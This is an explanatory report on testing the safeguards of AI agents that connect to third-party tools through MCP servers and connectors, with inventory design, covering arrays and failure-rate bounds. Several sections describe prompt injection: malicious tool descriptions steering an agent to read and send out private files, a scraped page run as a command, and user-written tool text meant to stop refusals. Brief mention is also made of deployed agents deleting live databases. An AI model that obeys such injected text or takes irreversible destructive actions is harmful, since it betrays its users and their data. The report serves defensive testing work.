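# Testing the safeguards of AI agents that accept third-party tools

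## How an agent comes to use tools its developer never tested

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and may take several steps towards a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call to read data, compute something or change something outside the agent, such as a function that searches a mailbox or refunds a customer. A language model without tools only produces text, which somebody else has to act on. With tools, its text can move money or delete files, so an agent's safeguards have to cover what it does as well as what it writes.

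The companies that build agents write some of the tools themselves. A first-party tool is one that the agent's developer both builds and operates. A third-party tool is one that someone else builds or operates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement that first opened ChatGPT to outside tools, describes a borderline case. OpenAI ran a web browser and a code interpreter on its own systems, and it published the code of a document-retrieval tool for other developers to host. Under this definition, the browser is first-party, but another developer's copy of the retrieval tool is third-party even though OpenAI wrote the code, because OpenAI does not control what that copy contains or returns.

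Third-party tools usually reach an agent through a connector, which is any packaged link between an agent and an outside service. Vendors also call connectors plugins, apps or integrations, sometimes on the same page. A directory is the agent developer's own catalogue of connectors that users can switch on. A user or company can also add a custom connector from outside the directory by entering its address. The agent's developer does not review custom connectors.

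An agent's configuration is the set of tools, permissions and settings it runs with in one session. Two people using the same agent may have quite different configurations, one with a calendar attached and the other with a payroll system and a server that a colleague wrote last week. A pre-launch claim is a developer's statement, made before release and backed by tests, about how well an agent's safeguards hold. Such claims are difficult to make because users will run the agent in configurations other than the ones the developer tested.

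### One tool call, step by step

Most agents now find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through the protocol. It may run on the user's computer or on a company's machines. The application that contains the model, such as Claude Desktop, is called the host. The steps below combine the weather example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which is part of the specification, with the walkthrough in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*.

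1. The host asks the server what it offers, with a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with an entry for each tool. The weather tool's entry has a name (`get_weather`), a description in plain English ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema for the input, with one required field and a note on how to fill it in. The server's author wrote all of this.
2. The host merges the entries from every connected server into one registry that the model can read. The weather tool's description now sits beside those of the mailbox and the payment system. A host with a great many servers can load entries as the model needs them.
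3. The user asks about New York. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The specification's term for this is "model-controlled": the user need not name the tool or even know that it exists.
4. The host shows the user the proposed call and waits for approval, or it sends the call straight on.
5. The server receives the call (`tools/call`), runs its own code and returns text, in this case that New York is partly cloudy at 72°F. The host adds the text to the conversation. The model reads it, then answers the user or makes another call.

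Approval is the step that users see. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny tool calls (its wording is "SHOULD"), and it leaves the form of the interaction to each host.

ChatGPT's developer mode, a setting for people who connect their own servers, shows one way a host can use that freedom. By default, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a write action, and the user can have it remember an approval for the rest of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it tells reads from writes by a label, `readOnlyHint`, which the server supplies, and it treats any tool without the label as a write. That default protects against an author who carelessly omits the label, but does much less against a dishonest one who puts it on a tool that deletes records. The MCP specification requires hosts to treat such labels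 as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a server the user found yesterday hardly counts as trusted. According to OpenAI's help page *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, confirmation depends on app permissions, the action's context and its potential impact, and some especially risky actions are blocked outright, so the label alone may no longer determine whether ChatGPT asks for confirmation.

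### Where an outsider's words reach the model

Outside text reaches the model when the tool list arrives and again when a tool returns a result. Along with tool names and descriptions, a server can send general instructions on how to use its tools together. OpenAI recommends making the first 512 characters of these instructions self-contained. Hosts should also pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its call.

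The text in a tool's result may come from someone other than the server's developer. Even a non-malicious mail connector returns whatever a stranger wrote in an e-mail, and a browser returns whatever is on the page. Results also remain in the conversation after the message for which the user selected the tool. ChatGPT users select apps message by message, but OpenAI notes that they can keep discussing an app's earlier results without selecting it again.

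Prompt injection is text in a tool's description or output that makes the agent follow someone other than its user. It is possible because the user's request and the tool's text share a context, and the model has to work out from the words themselves which ones carry authority. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, compare MCP servers with ordinary software packages. An ordinary package's description is for people to read and hardly ever affects what the program does, whereas an MCP server's description goes to the model and influences which tool it picks, what arguments it sends and what it does next.

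A malicious server can do harm without containing any malicious code. Its text can steer the model into using the host's built-in tools, reading a private file with one and sending it out with another. A developer might have tested both tools thoroughly, found nothing wrong with either, and still see them leak the file once a third party's tool description is in the context.

Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host enforces these limits. This helps against a server designed only to eavesdrop, but a server's text can still influence the model, which has access to the conversation and the other servers' tools.

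A host also cannot simply strip out text that tries to steer the model, because tool descriptions are meant to do that. OpenAI tells tool developers to include "Use this when…" guidance so that the model picks the right tool among similar ones. An attacker may write a description that looks much the same but steers the model to serve the attacker.

### From twelve plugins to any address

In March 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins with twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Only a small set of users had access, and developers had to join a waitlist. Each plugin came with a file containing one description for people and another for the model, and ChatGPT put the documentation for the user's enabled plugins into the model's context. This design already had the main parts of an MCP call. But with only twelve partners, a team could plausibly try every plugin before users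 got it, and OpenAI limited its own browser to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms.

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 to replace the separate connections that developers had to build for each data source. The announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, offered ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, and invited anyone to write more. This probably affected testing more than was apparent at the time, because someone who writes one MCP server can offer it to every agent that supports the protocol, even if the agents' developers have never heard of it.

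OpenAI adopted the standard in stages during 2025, first in its products for programmers. In September it added developer mode to ChatGPT, which let Plus and Pro subscribers connect remote MCP servers of their choice, including ones that could write data as well as read it. The company called the feature "powerful but dangerous" and warned of prompt injection, mistaken write actions that destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. VentureBeat described an OpenAI demonstration in which ChatGPT itself coordinated two companies' connectors, processing a refund through a Stripe connector and then sending a Slack message about it through a Zapier connector.

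The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 was mainly about scale. The maintainers' release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that the protocol became stateless. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of a server can answer it. The revision also tightened authorization. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that Claude's directory listed over 950 servers.

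The revised specification lets a server show different tools to callers with different authorization, so a tester may not see the same tools as a customer. It also allows the list of tools to change over time. A host can subscribe to notices of changes, but the walkthrough describes their delivery as best effort and recommends that hosts also check for changes themselves.

By October 2026 a ChatGPT user no longer had to turn on developer mode to add a custom server. According to OpenAI's help page, the user opens the Plugins menu, chooses "Add custom MCP server", enters a name and a public address, sets up the sign-in, ticks a box marked "I understand and want to continue" and creates the plugin. A private server can connect through a tunnel instead of a public address. Whoever adds the server is responsible for vetting it.

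The feature works only on the web, and in company workspaces administrators control who may add servers and which ones colleagues can use. According to OpenAI's help page, only Business, Enterprise and Education customers get full MCP support, while Pro users get read access only. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's developer-mode guide still listed Plus and Pro among the plans with write tools, so either the policy had tightened or the two pages are inconsistent. Even with these limits, a user can connect the model to a server that nobody at OpenAI has examined by filling in one form and ticking one checkbox. The user can then combine first-party and third-party apps in a single prompt, according to the help page.

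### Two adversaries

Anyone who tests such an agent has to decide whom to test it against, and there are two quite different candidates.

One kind of attacker is an outsider who turns the agent against its user. This may be the tool's provider, an intruder who has taken over the provider's server, or whoever wrote a web page or e-mail that a legitimate tool fetches. Huang and colleagues study malicious providers. They assume that the attacker publishes a useful-looking server in a public marketplace, that the user's requests are innocent, and that nobody has tampered with the host or model.

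The other adversary is a user who adds tools to do harm, perhaps because a tool gives the agent an ability or a source of data that its developer left out. Nobody is deceiving this user, so the relevant defenses are the developer's misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop users from getting harmful help. These include refusal training, classifiers that screen conversations, and account monitoring.

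In a 2023 announcement, OpenAI described what its red-teamers, the people it asked to attack the system before release, had found about plugins. Without safeguards, plugins could perform prompt injection, send fraudulent e-mails and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI also raised the concern that plugins would make "bad actors" more capable.

A safeguard against malicious third parties may be useless against malicious users, and vice versa. A confirmation prompt lets an innocent user stop a transfer that a hostile web page started, but a user who wants the transfer will click yes, and will have ticked the risk checkbox just as readily. Monitoring for suspicious customers may miss an innocent user whose agent has been following an attacker's instructions.

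Hostile users and hostile servers can reach the model by the same route. A user who runs a custom server can write anything into its tool descriptions and results, including text meant to persuade the model not to refuse. This is not prompt injection as defined above, because the agent is still following its user, even though an outsider could use the same words. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, or the share of scenarios in which the attacker does so within a stated number of attempts. A low rate against hostile servers is no evidence about hostile users, so a single figure for "safety with third-party tools" is ambiguous unless testers state which adversary it covers.

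Both adversaries can also wait until after launch to act. A provider can publish a new server or rewrite an old one, and a user can write a server that no one else will ever see. Before launch, the developer can test the connectors that exist and build hostile ones that resemble those that might appear later. This leaves open whether a claim based on those tests can cover tools that did not exist when the developer made it, or only the tools the developer could name at the time.

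## Listing what the agent can reach

Someone has to list what an agent can do before anyone tests its safeguards. Testers will draw their sample from this list, and the pre-launch claim will have to include how much of it the tests covered.

Each entry should be an action rather than a connector, because one connector can allow several actions. A mail connector may let the agent search, send and delete messages, and set up a forwarding rule. A developer who lists only "mail" leaves out the forwarding rule, which an attacker could use to get a copy of every future message.

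A developer can complete the list for its first-party tools and check it against the code, because its own engineers wrote the functions and no new function reaches users until the company releases it. For a third-party connector, the developer can start with a `tools/list` request, which Knostic, a security company, used to survey MCP servers exposed on the internet without calling any of their tools. But the developer usually can't check the reply against the server's code. For custom connectors, it can't send the request before launch because it doesn't know the servers' addresses and some of the servers don't exist yet.

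### What 177,436 public tools do

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tried to list the public part of this ecosystem for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. Stein collected candidates from GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, then checked coverage against two popular lists of servers. GitHub projects had to have at least one star (roughly a user's bookmark) and the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README file (the introductory page). Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, then removed entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. This cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, about nine per server. Stein took the tools from the projects' documentation, so undocumented tools are missing.

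Stein sorted the tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse or plan. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a cryptocurrency balance. Claude assigned the labels. Human validators with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing Claude's answers, and agreed with it 81% of the time.

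Claude also labelled tools as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's database, while a general-purpose tool gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the web or a computer's desktop. The validators agreed with Claude on 72% of these labels, which is rather low for a choice between two options.

Half of the published tools were perception tools and 36% were action tools. Stein estimated use from downloads and found that action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, although they made up only about 14% of published tools. Servers that could act as well as read accounted for 94% of general-purpose server downloads. Software and IT tools made up 67% of all tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance was a smaller area, but the number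 of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The share of new servers that showed signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces such as the signature lines that coding agents add to their changes, the agents' settings files, and the accounts of known AI bots. A single trace was enough, so the figure doesn't show how much of a server an AI wrote. It also misses code that people pasted from a chatbot, and Stein thinks it understates AI assistance overall. Inventories are harder to keep complete when an office worker who can't program can plausibly have a server running within a day, and that server may never appear on GitHub. Stein expects this kind of monitoring to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

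### What the download counts leave out

"Use" in these figures means downloads from npm and PyPI, two public repositories from which programmers install software. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data. Downloads also measure how often a server is installed, not how often it runs. A cloud machine rebuilt every night may download a server each time and never call it, while a copy that runs all day on a laptop may count only once.

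The download data mostly leave out people who use an assistant like Claude or ChatGPT at work and switch on a ready-made connector from its directory, because neither those connectors nor remote servers need a download. Stein cautions that the figures may mainly show which tools developers are trying out. Stein also compared them with Smithery's own use counts, which include remote servers. IT tools made up 80% of uses there and 90% of downloads, so the download data do seem to lean towards programmers, but not enormously. However, Smithery's users are probably quite technical too.

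The method also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with twenty tools gets more weight than a server with one. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the downloads from npm, so the shares would shift noticeably if Claude mislabelled a few of them. The move towards action tools is large enough that its direction is probably right, but the 65% figure is a share of installations rather than of what agents actually do.

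### Why a browser or a code tool defeats the list

An inventory can list each of an agent's tools correctly and still leave a reader with little idea of what the agent might do. A reader can largely infer what a narrow tool does from its name, such as `pay_invoice`. The effect of a browser action depends on the page, so the same click can open a menu on one site and delete a customer's record on another. With a code tool, the model writes the action itself, as a program that can contact any service the network allows.

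Stein gives the example of a user's Google Drive, which ChatGPT can reach in three ways: through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies the login, or through a code tool if the user supplies an API token (a password for programs). If a company removes the dedicated tool after a bad test result, Drive no longer appears in the company's inventory, but the agent may still be able to read and change the files through the browser or the code tool.

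The browser and the code tool are often first-party, which complicates the claim that a developer can finish its first-party list. A developer can list every function it built, but it can list every action those functions make possible only if they are narrow or something restricts what they can access. Stein's dataset has the same gap, because it shows how common general-purpose tools are but can't be used to meaningfully classify what agents do with them.

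For a browser or a code tool, the developer can list the accounts the agent is signed in to, the keys it holds and the addresses the network lets it contact. This list is much shorter than a list of every possible action, and a company can check it, although it will be out of date if the user signs in to another site. Companies already do something similar with employees, who can reach almost anything with a web browser. They mostly control which accounts an employee has instead of trying to list every possible click.

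### How many servers there are

Nobody has a full count of third-party tools. In June 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, searched GitHub and found 17,845 projects that were probably MCP servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted 8,401 valid projects across six marketplaces and classed more than half of them as low-value or abandoned. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed servers. These counts surely overlap by an unknown amount, so they can't be added to get a total.

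Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* looked for servers that answer on the open internet, whether or not anyone had listed them. On 28 April 2026 it found 12,520 services. Of these, 687 offered control over a system, including the ability to run commands on it. A search like this won't find a server that runs only on a user's laptop or inside a company's network.

The official MCP registry lists servers but not their tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. To find the tools, Kraishan had to fetch source code from GitHub, and recovered definitions from 4,238 of 13,051 repositories while reading at most 40 files from each. Kraishan also found 7,156 servers with no stars, which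 Stein's one-star minimum would have excluded.

Third-party tools include plug-ins as well as MCP servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released an open-source agent application called Harness in August 2026. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek Harness*, the application had about 35,000 third-party plug-ins by early November, and about 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. DeepSeek was still planning an official marketplace, so it had no store in which to review these plug-ins when they appeared.

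The 35,000 figure is not comparable with the server counts, because "plug-in" has a broader meaning in Harness. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*, the models, the storage and even the sandbox (the closed-off space where the agent's code runs) are plug-ins that developers can replace. An inventory for such an agent would have to record who wrote both the tools and the sandbox.

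### What to record about each tool

An inventory entry needs five fields: who operates the tool, what it reads, what it changes, whether anyone can undo the change, and who can alter the tool.

The operator is whoever runs the machine that receives the call, and may not be the party named on the listing. Stein marked 8,469 tools as coming from "official" servers, which registered companies such as PayPal and Stripe publish. Those servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so at least the publisher is easy to identify for many popular tools. But OX also found servers behind consumer tunnels, which give a private computer a public address, and servers on expired domains, where anyone who buys the domain could start receiving the agent's calls.

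The entry for what a tool reads should also cover who can write that material and what the agent sends out to read it. A price list that two colleagues maintain is a much less likely source of prompt injection than a mailbox. A search tool counts as a perception tool, but its operator still receives the search terms, which might include a client's name and the word "bankruptcy".

Stein's classification of payment tools is a better model for listing the changes an agent can make than a vague label like "handles payments". It separates servers that only show past payments from those that create a payment request, those that pay through another company such as Stripe, and those that pay directly. A mistake with the first kind might expose some data, but one with the last might send money that nobody can recover.

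Stein leaves reversibility to future research, so developers will have to assess it themselves. A useful entry would state who can undo the action and for how long. Deleting a file may be harmless while it remains in the trash folder. A calendar event is easy to delete, but the guests will already have received their invitations. Stein mentions deployed agents that deleted live databases and attributes such incidents to tools that allowed irreversible actions.

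The list should record who can alter each tool, as well as who operates it today. That includes anyone who can change the code, the description that the model reads or the address that receives the calls. Kraishan found 370 registry servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their names, most of them probably for routine reasons.

### An office assistant

Consider an invented office assistant that a developer wants to sell to ordinary companies. It has a browser, in which employees sign in to their work accounts, and a code tool that runs programs in a sandbox with internet access. Both are first-party. The assistant also has a directory of 40 third-party connectors, and employees may add custom ones. One employee has added a small server that a colleague wrote to look up suppliers. The entries for five of the tools might look like this:

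| Tool | Who operates it | What it reads | What it changes | Can anyone undo it? | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: `click` | The developer | Any page the employee can open, including strangers' pages | Whatever the click does on that site | Depends on the site | The developer; site owners can change what a click does |
| Code tool: `run_code` | The developer | Uploaded files and any address the sandbox can contact | Files in the sandbox, plus any outside service for which it has a key | Inside the sandbox, yes; outside, it depends | The developer, and the authors of any software the code downloads |
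| File storage connector: `search_files` | The storage company | Every file the employee can open, including files that outsiders shared | Nothing, but the company receives the search terms | Nothing to undo, but nobody can take back the search terms | The storage company |
| Mail connector: `send_email` | The mail company | Only the message and addresses the agent supplies | Puts a message in someone else's mailbox | No, once the message has left | The mail company |
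| Custom connector: `look_up_supplier` | The colleague | A supplier list, according to its description | Nothing, according to its description | Unknown | The colleague, and anyone else who controls the server or its address |

A tool with a complete entry can still be unsafe. The `send_email` entry is among the easiest to fill in, but the tool can send a confidential file to a competitor, and no one can undo that. The two first-party tools have a known operator but can change almost anything. The browser can pay an invoice on any banking site where the employee has signed in, even though none of the five tools is a payment tool.

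The developer could list every tool in the directory before launch. At Stein's average of about nine tools per server, 40 connectors would have roughly 370 tools. At Kraishan's average of about 16 per repository, which excludes repositories where the scanner found no tools, they would have about 650. Either list would take a few weeks of tedious work, much less than listing the tools in Claude's directory, which has hundreds of servers.

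The developer could not have written the `look_up_supplier` entry before launch, because the colleague hadn't written the server yet. But the developer can still give custom connectors a single line in the inventory, with "anyone" as the operator and "unknown" in the other fields. Without that line, the inventory will look complete, and a customer reading it will have no reason to suspect that employees can add tools the developer has never seen.

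## How many combinations there are, and what a sample can show

The developer of the office assistant can list the roughly 370 tools behind its 40 connectors, but employees will switch on different combinations of connectors. There are 40 ways to choose one connector, 780 ways to choose two and 9,880 ways to choose three, or 10,700 combinations in total. At ten minutes each, one machine could test them all in about 74 days, and a company with a few dozen machines could do it over a weekend. But some employees will switch on more than three connectors, and there are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of all sizes.

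The public ecosystem has even more combinations, since the 177,436 tools that Stein catalogued form about 15.7 billion pairs. Testing one pair a second would take about 500 years. Nobody will ever use most of these pairs together, so the figure overstates the work needed, but the developer doesn't know before launch which pairs to leave out.

### Why the count has no useful limit

Permissions add to the count. If each connector can be either read-only or able to write, the 10,700 sets become 82,240. Order matters too, because reading a confidential file and then opening a stranger's web page is riskier than the reverse. An agent that makes ten calls, each to any of three connectors, can make them in 59,049 sequences.

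A patient tester could list all of those, but not every version of the text that tools might return. An e-mail of 200 words, each drawn from a list of 1,000 common ones, has 10^600 possible versions. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and an attacker needs only one that works. The number is finite because a model can read only so much text at once, but that limit is too high to help in planning tests.

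Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that developers have no general way to prove, rather than test, the safety of agents that can run arbitrary programs. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires working out whether the first program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle but is "PSPACE-complete", which means that every known method can take impractically long in the worst case.

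The proof assumes an agent with a general computing tool. The office assistant comes close to that because it has a code tool, but an agent with only a calendar and a supplier list doesn't. The result rules out a checker that gives the right answer in every case. It doesn't show how often agents go wrong in practice, which a developer can still try to estimate.

### Covering every pair with nine configurations

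Ordinary software also has too many combinations of settings to test them all, and engineers have a standard way to choose which ones to test. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains it with the example of a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Testing every pair of settings will expose this failure, which varying one setting at a time may miss.

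NIST researchers studied how many factors real failures involve. In a NASA database application, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. The percentages rose similarly in the other systems they studied, and no failure needed more than six factors. Kuhn and colleagues call this pattern the interaction rule. If it holds, a tester needs to try only every small combination of settings rather than every complete configuration, and one test can include many small combinations.

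A covering array is a table of tests in which each row is a test and each column is a setting. In an array of strength *t*, every combination of values for any *t* columns appears in at least one row, hence the name "t-way testing". Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a word processor with ten formatting options, such as bold and underline, that can each be on or off. The options have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three options. Finding the smallest array is computationally hard in general, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, so most testers use software that gets reasonably close.

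For pairs of on/off switches, though, there is a neat construction that anyone can check by hand. Nine configurations are enough for 40 connectors:

1. Leave the first configuration empty. This covers "both off" for every pair.
2. Give each connector its own choice of five of the other eight configurations, and switch it on in those five. There are 56 ways to choose five from eight, so 40 connectors can all have different ones.
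3. Take any two connectors. Each is on in five of the eight configurations, so they must overlap somewhere, which covers "both on".
4. Their choices differ, so each connector is also on somewhere without the other. This covers the two remaining cases.

The number of configurations needed grows very slowly with the number of servers. By the same construction, 14 would cover every pair of the 950 or so servers in Claude's directory. Real products also restrict which settings can go together, which makes the arrays harder to build. *SeqTG* (2026) compared array-building methods on 100 randomly generated problems and found that two common tools, PICT and Jenny, used about 40% of their tests to cover the last 10% of interactions. Stopping at 90% to save time is defensible if the developer includes the coverage reached in the claim.

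### What the nine configurations miss

In the construction above, the eight non-empty configurations have an average of 25 connectors on. Few employees will have that many on at once. An agent with 25 connectors has hundreds of tool descriptions in its context, and may well choose tools differently from an agent with three. If the developer limits each test to three connectors, a test covers only three pairs with both connectors on, so the 780 pairs need at least 260 tests. That is still feasible, but far more than the nine tests in the construction above.

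A test can cover a pair of tools that the agent never uses together. Having the mail and storage connectors on together doesn't mean that the agent calls both, or that anything it reads in one ends up in the other. In conventional software the tester sets the inputs and the program follows a path, whereas an agent's model selects which tools to call and in what order. Kuhn and colleagues treat order separately, with "sequence-covering arrays", but a tester can only influence an agent's order through the choice of task. The useful record is therefore the sequence of tools the agent called, rather than the list of tools that were switched on.

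One failure can also hide others. Suppose one connector's description confuses the agent so badly that it stops at its first step. The other pairs in that configuration now count as covered, although the agent never reached them. With 25 connectors on at once, a single bad one can invalidate the results for all 300 pairs. The remedy is to fix or remove the connector and rerun the whole configuration.

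A covering array suits a program that does the same thing each time it gets the same input, but an agent may leak a file in one run and not in the next. If a configuration fails in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, so nine tests would need 261 runs.

The tester then has to recognise failures, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. A crash is easy to spot, but it is much harder to decide whether the agent should have sent a contract to the address it found in an e-mail thread. An automated grader will get some of these cases wrong, and any failures it misses will be counted as passes.

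Most of these problems can be fixed by spending money. Attackers pose a different problem because the interaction rule describes accidental bugs. Programmers don't usually write bugs that need seven conditions, but an attacker can write a tool that misbehaves only when the mail connector is on, the user works in finance and the date is after the launch. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* equates testing all *t*-way combinations with exhaustive testing only if every failure involves *t* or fewer factors, and an attacker can exceed that limit. Even for ordinary bugs, Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more.

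Covering arrays are still worth using because they can find accidental interference between connectors with relatively few tests. For instance, two tools may have similar names, and the agent may delete a record with the wrong one. The results are good evidence about such accidents but weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

### What 300 clean tests can show

To estimate a failure rate, the developer has to draw configurations at random. A covering array doesn't give one, because its configurations aren't a random sample.

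Suppose the developer draws 300 of the 10,700 sets, runs the same test on each and sees no failures. If 1% of the sets failed this test, the chance of drawing 300 that pass would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can therefore put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Over many repetitions, this method gives a true bound at least 95% of the time, but the 95% isn't the probability that this particular agent fails in fewer than 1% of sets.

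One percent of 10,700 is 107, so a perfect score on 300 tests is compatible with about 107 failing sets. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. To rule out a single failing set with the same confidence, the developer would have to test 95% of the sets, or 10,165 of them, and testing them all would take only slightly more work.

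One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. After fixing the problem, the developer would need a clean run on a new sample to bring the bound back to 1%. Rerunning the same 300 sets isn't enough, even if none fail, because the developer designed the fix with those sets in mind.

The result also depends on how the developer draws the sample. Sets of three make up 92% of the 10,700, so a sample of 300 in which every set is equally likely would contain about 277 triples, 22 pairs and one connector on its own. If most employees only ever switch on mail and a calendar, testers would learn hardly anything from this sample about the set those employees use. The developer could give popular connectors more weight, but before launch it has to guess which ones will be popular. Each set also passes only on the tasks that the testers tried with it, so a bound from one task per set,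 such as summarising the morning's e-mail, doesn't apply to paying invoices.

### One percent of what?

An attacker can usually try more than once, so a 1% failure rate per attempt understates the risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred.

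The formula needs a failure rate per attempt, but the 300 tests measured the share of sets in which a failure occurred, which can be very different. If an agent always fails on 1% of the sets and never fails on the other 99%, an attacker who is stuck with one user's configuration has a 1% chance of success, whether they try once or a hundred times. If an agent instead fails at random in 1% of runs on every set, the same attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within a hundred tries. A single run on each of 300 sets can't distinguish these two agents, so a developer who intends to publish a failure rate should probably first run some of the sets many times to tell which case applies.

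Treating attempts as independent also assumes that attackers don't learn from failure. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the wording, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. The attack success rates under "Testing against hostile or compromised tools" give some indication of how much this matters.

The sampling bound doesn't apply when the attacker chooses the configuration. A user who wants harmful help can try sets of connectors until one works. If the safeguards fail for 107 of the 10,700 sets, this takes about 100 tries on average, and the user can then keep using the set that worked and tell others about it. An outsider who publishes a connector doesn't control what else the victim has switched on, but can write an attack for the two or three connectors that nearly everybody uses. In both cases, the risk depends on the worst configurations the attacker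 can reach, which can be terrible even when the average over random configurations is low.

The bound also stops holding when new tools are added. If the developer adds a 41st connector, there are 821 new sets of one to three, and none of them could have been in the sample. A custom connector has the same effect, but the developer doesn't know about it. Stein's 19,388 public servers appeared over 16 months, or about 1,200 a month on average, so a bound on sets of public servers would be out of date almost immediately.

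### Where Pynt's 92% comes from

Pynt (2025), a company that sells security software, published a much-repeated estimate of how risk grows as people add MCP servers. It examined 281 popular servers and found that 72% exposed a sensitive capability, such as running code or changing files, and 13% took in text from untrusted sources, such as e-mail or web pages. Nine percent did both. Pynt put the "exploitation risk" at 9% for one server, 36% for two and 92% for ten.

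The article *MCP Poses Security Risks* gives a figure of 71% for five servers and reports that Golan Yosef, who did the analysis, didn't disclose the formula. The 92% figure for ten servers is well above the 61% (1 − 0.91^10) that would result if each server had an independent 9% chance of being dangerous. The figure is higher because two servers can supply one trait each. Pynt's *State of MCP Security* describes this case, in which one server brings in the attacker's text and another can act on it.

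A formula that includes this case reproduces all five published figures. It treats the 72%, 13% and 9% as separate groups, which leaves 6% of servers with neither trait. On this reading, 78% of servers take no untrusted text and 19% have no sensitive capability. The chance that *n* servers drawn at random have both traits between them is then 1 − 0.78^*n* − 0.19^*n* + 0.06^*n*. The formula is a reconstruction, not Pynt's own account, but it is unlikely to match all five figures by coincidence.

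There's a problem with it, however. Pynt describes the 9% as servers that combine "both above traits", which suggests that they are already part of the 72% and the 13%. If so, the groups overlap and the figures come out lower:

| Servers | Published by Pynt | Only servers with both traits count | Traits can come from different servers, separate groups | Traits can come from different servers, overlapping groups |
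|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 75% |

If the reconstruction is right, either the press release describes the groups badly or the 92% should be 75%. In both cases, risky combinations arise quickly as people add servers, and a reviewer who looks at servers one at a time will miss most of them.

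But the 92% figure measures exposure, and calculating it doesn't require attacking anything. The formula has no term for the model, so the result is the same whether an agent obeys every instruction it reads or ignores them all. It also leaves out approval prompts and assumes that people pick servers at random. The web page for Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* labels the figures "High-risk", which is fair. VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* reported them as a "92% probability of exploitation", although Pynt's own phrase, "exploitation risk", was already close to that claim.

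Pynt also attacked some real setups. In one, a web-scraping server fetched a page the attacker had written, the client treated part of the page as an instruction, and a third component ran it as a command. This shows that such chains work, but we can't calculate a success rate from a handful of successes. The measure also helps little with agents that have general-purpose tools, because a tool like the office assistant's browser has both traits by itself, before anyone adds a connector.

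### Do combinations cause harm that single tools don't?

In theory, components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with a small example in which two capabilities are harmless alone but together unlock a forbidden one. Reading a private file and sending it out, as in the leak described earlier, would be such a pair. Approving each component separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the combination is safe. The paper adds that "pairwise" graphs can't show this effect, meaning diagrams whose arrows each run from one capability to another and so can't express "needs both". This is not a criticism of pairwise testing, since a test with both tools switched on could find the problem.

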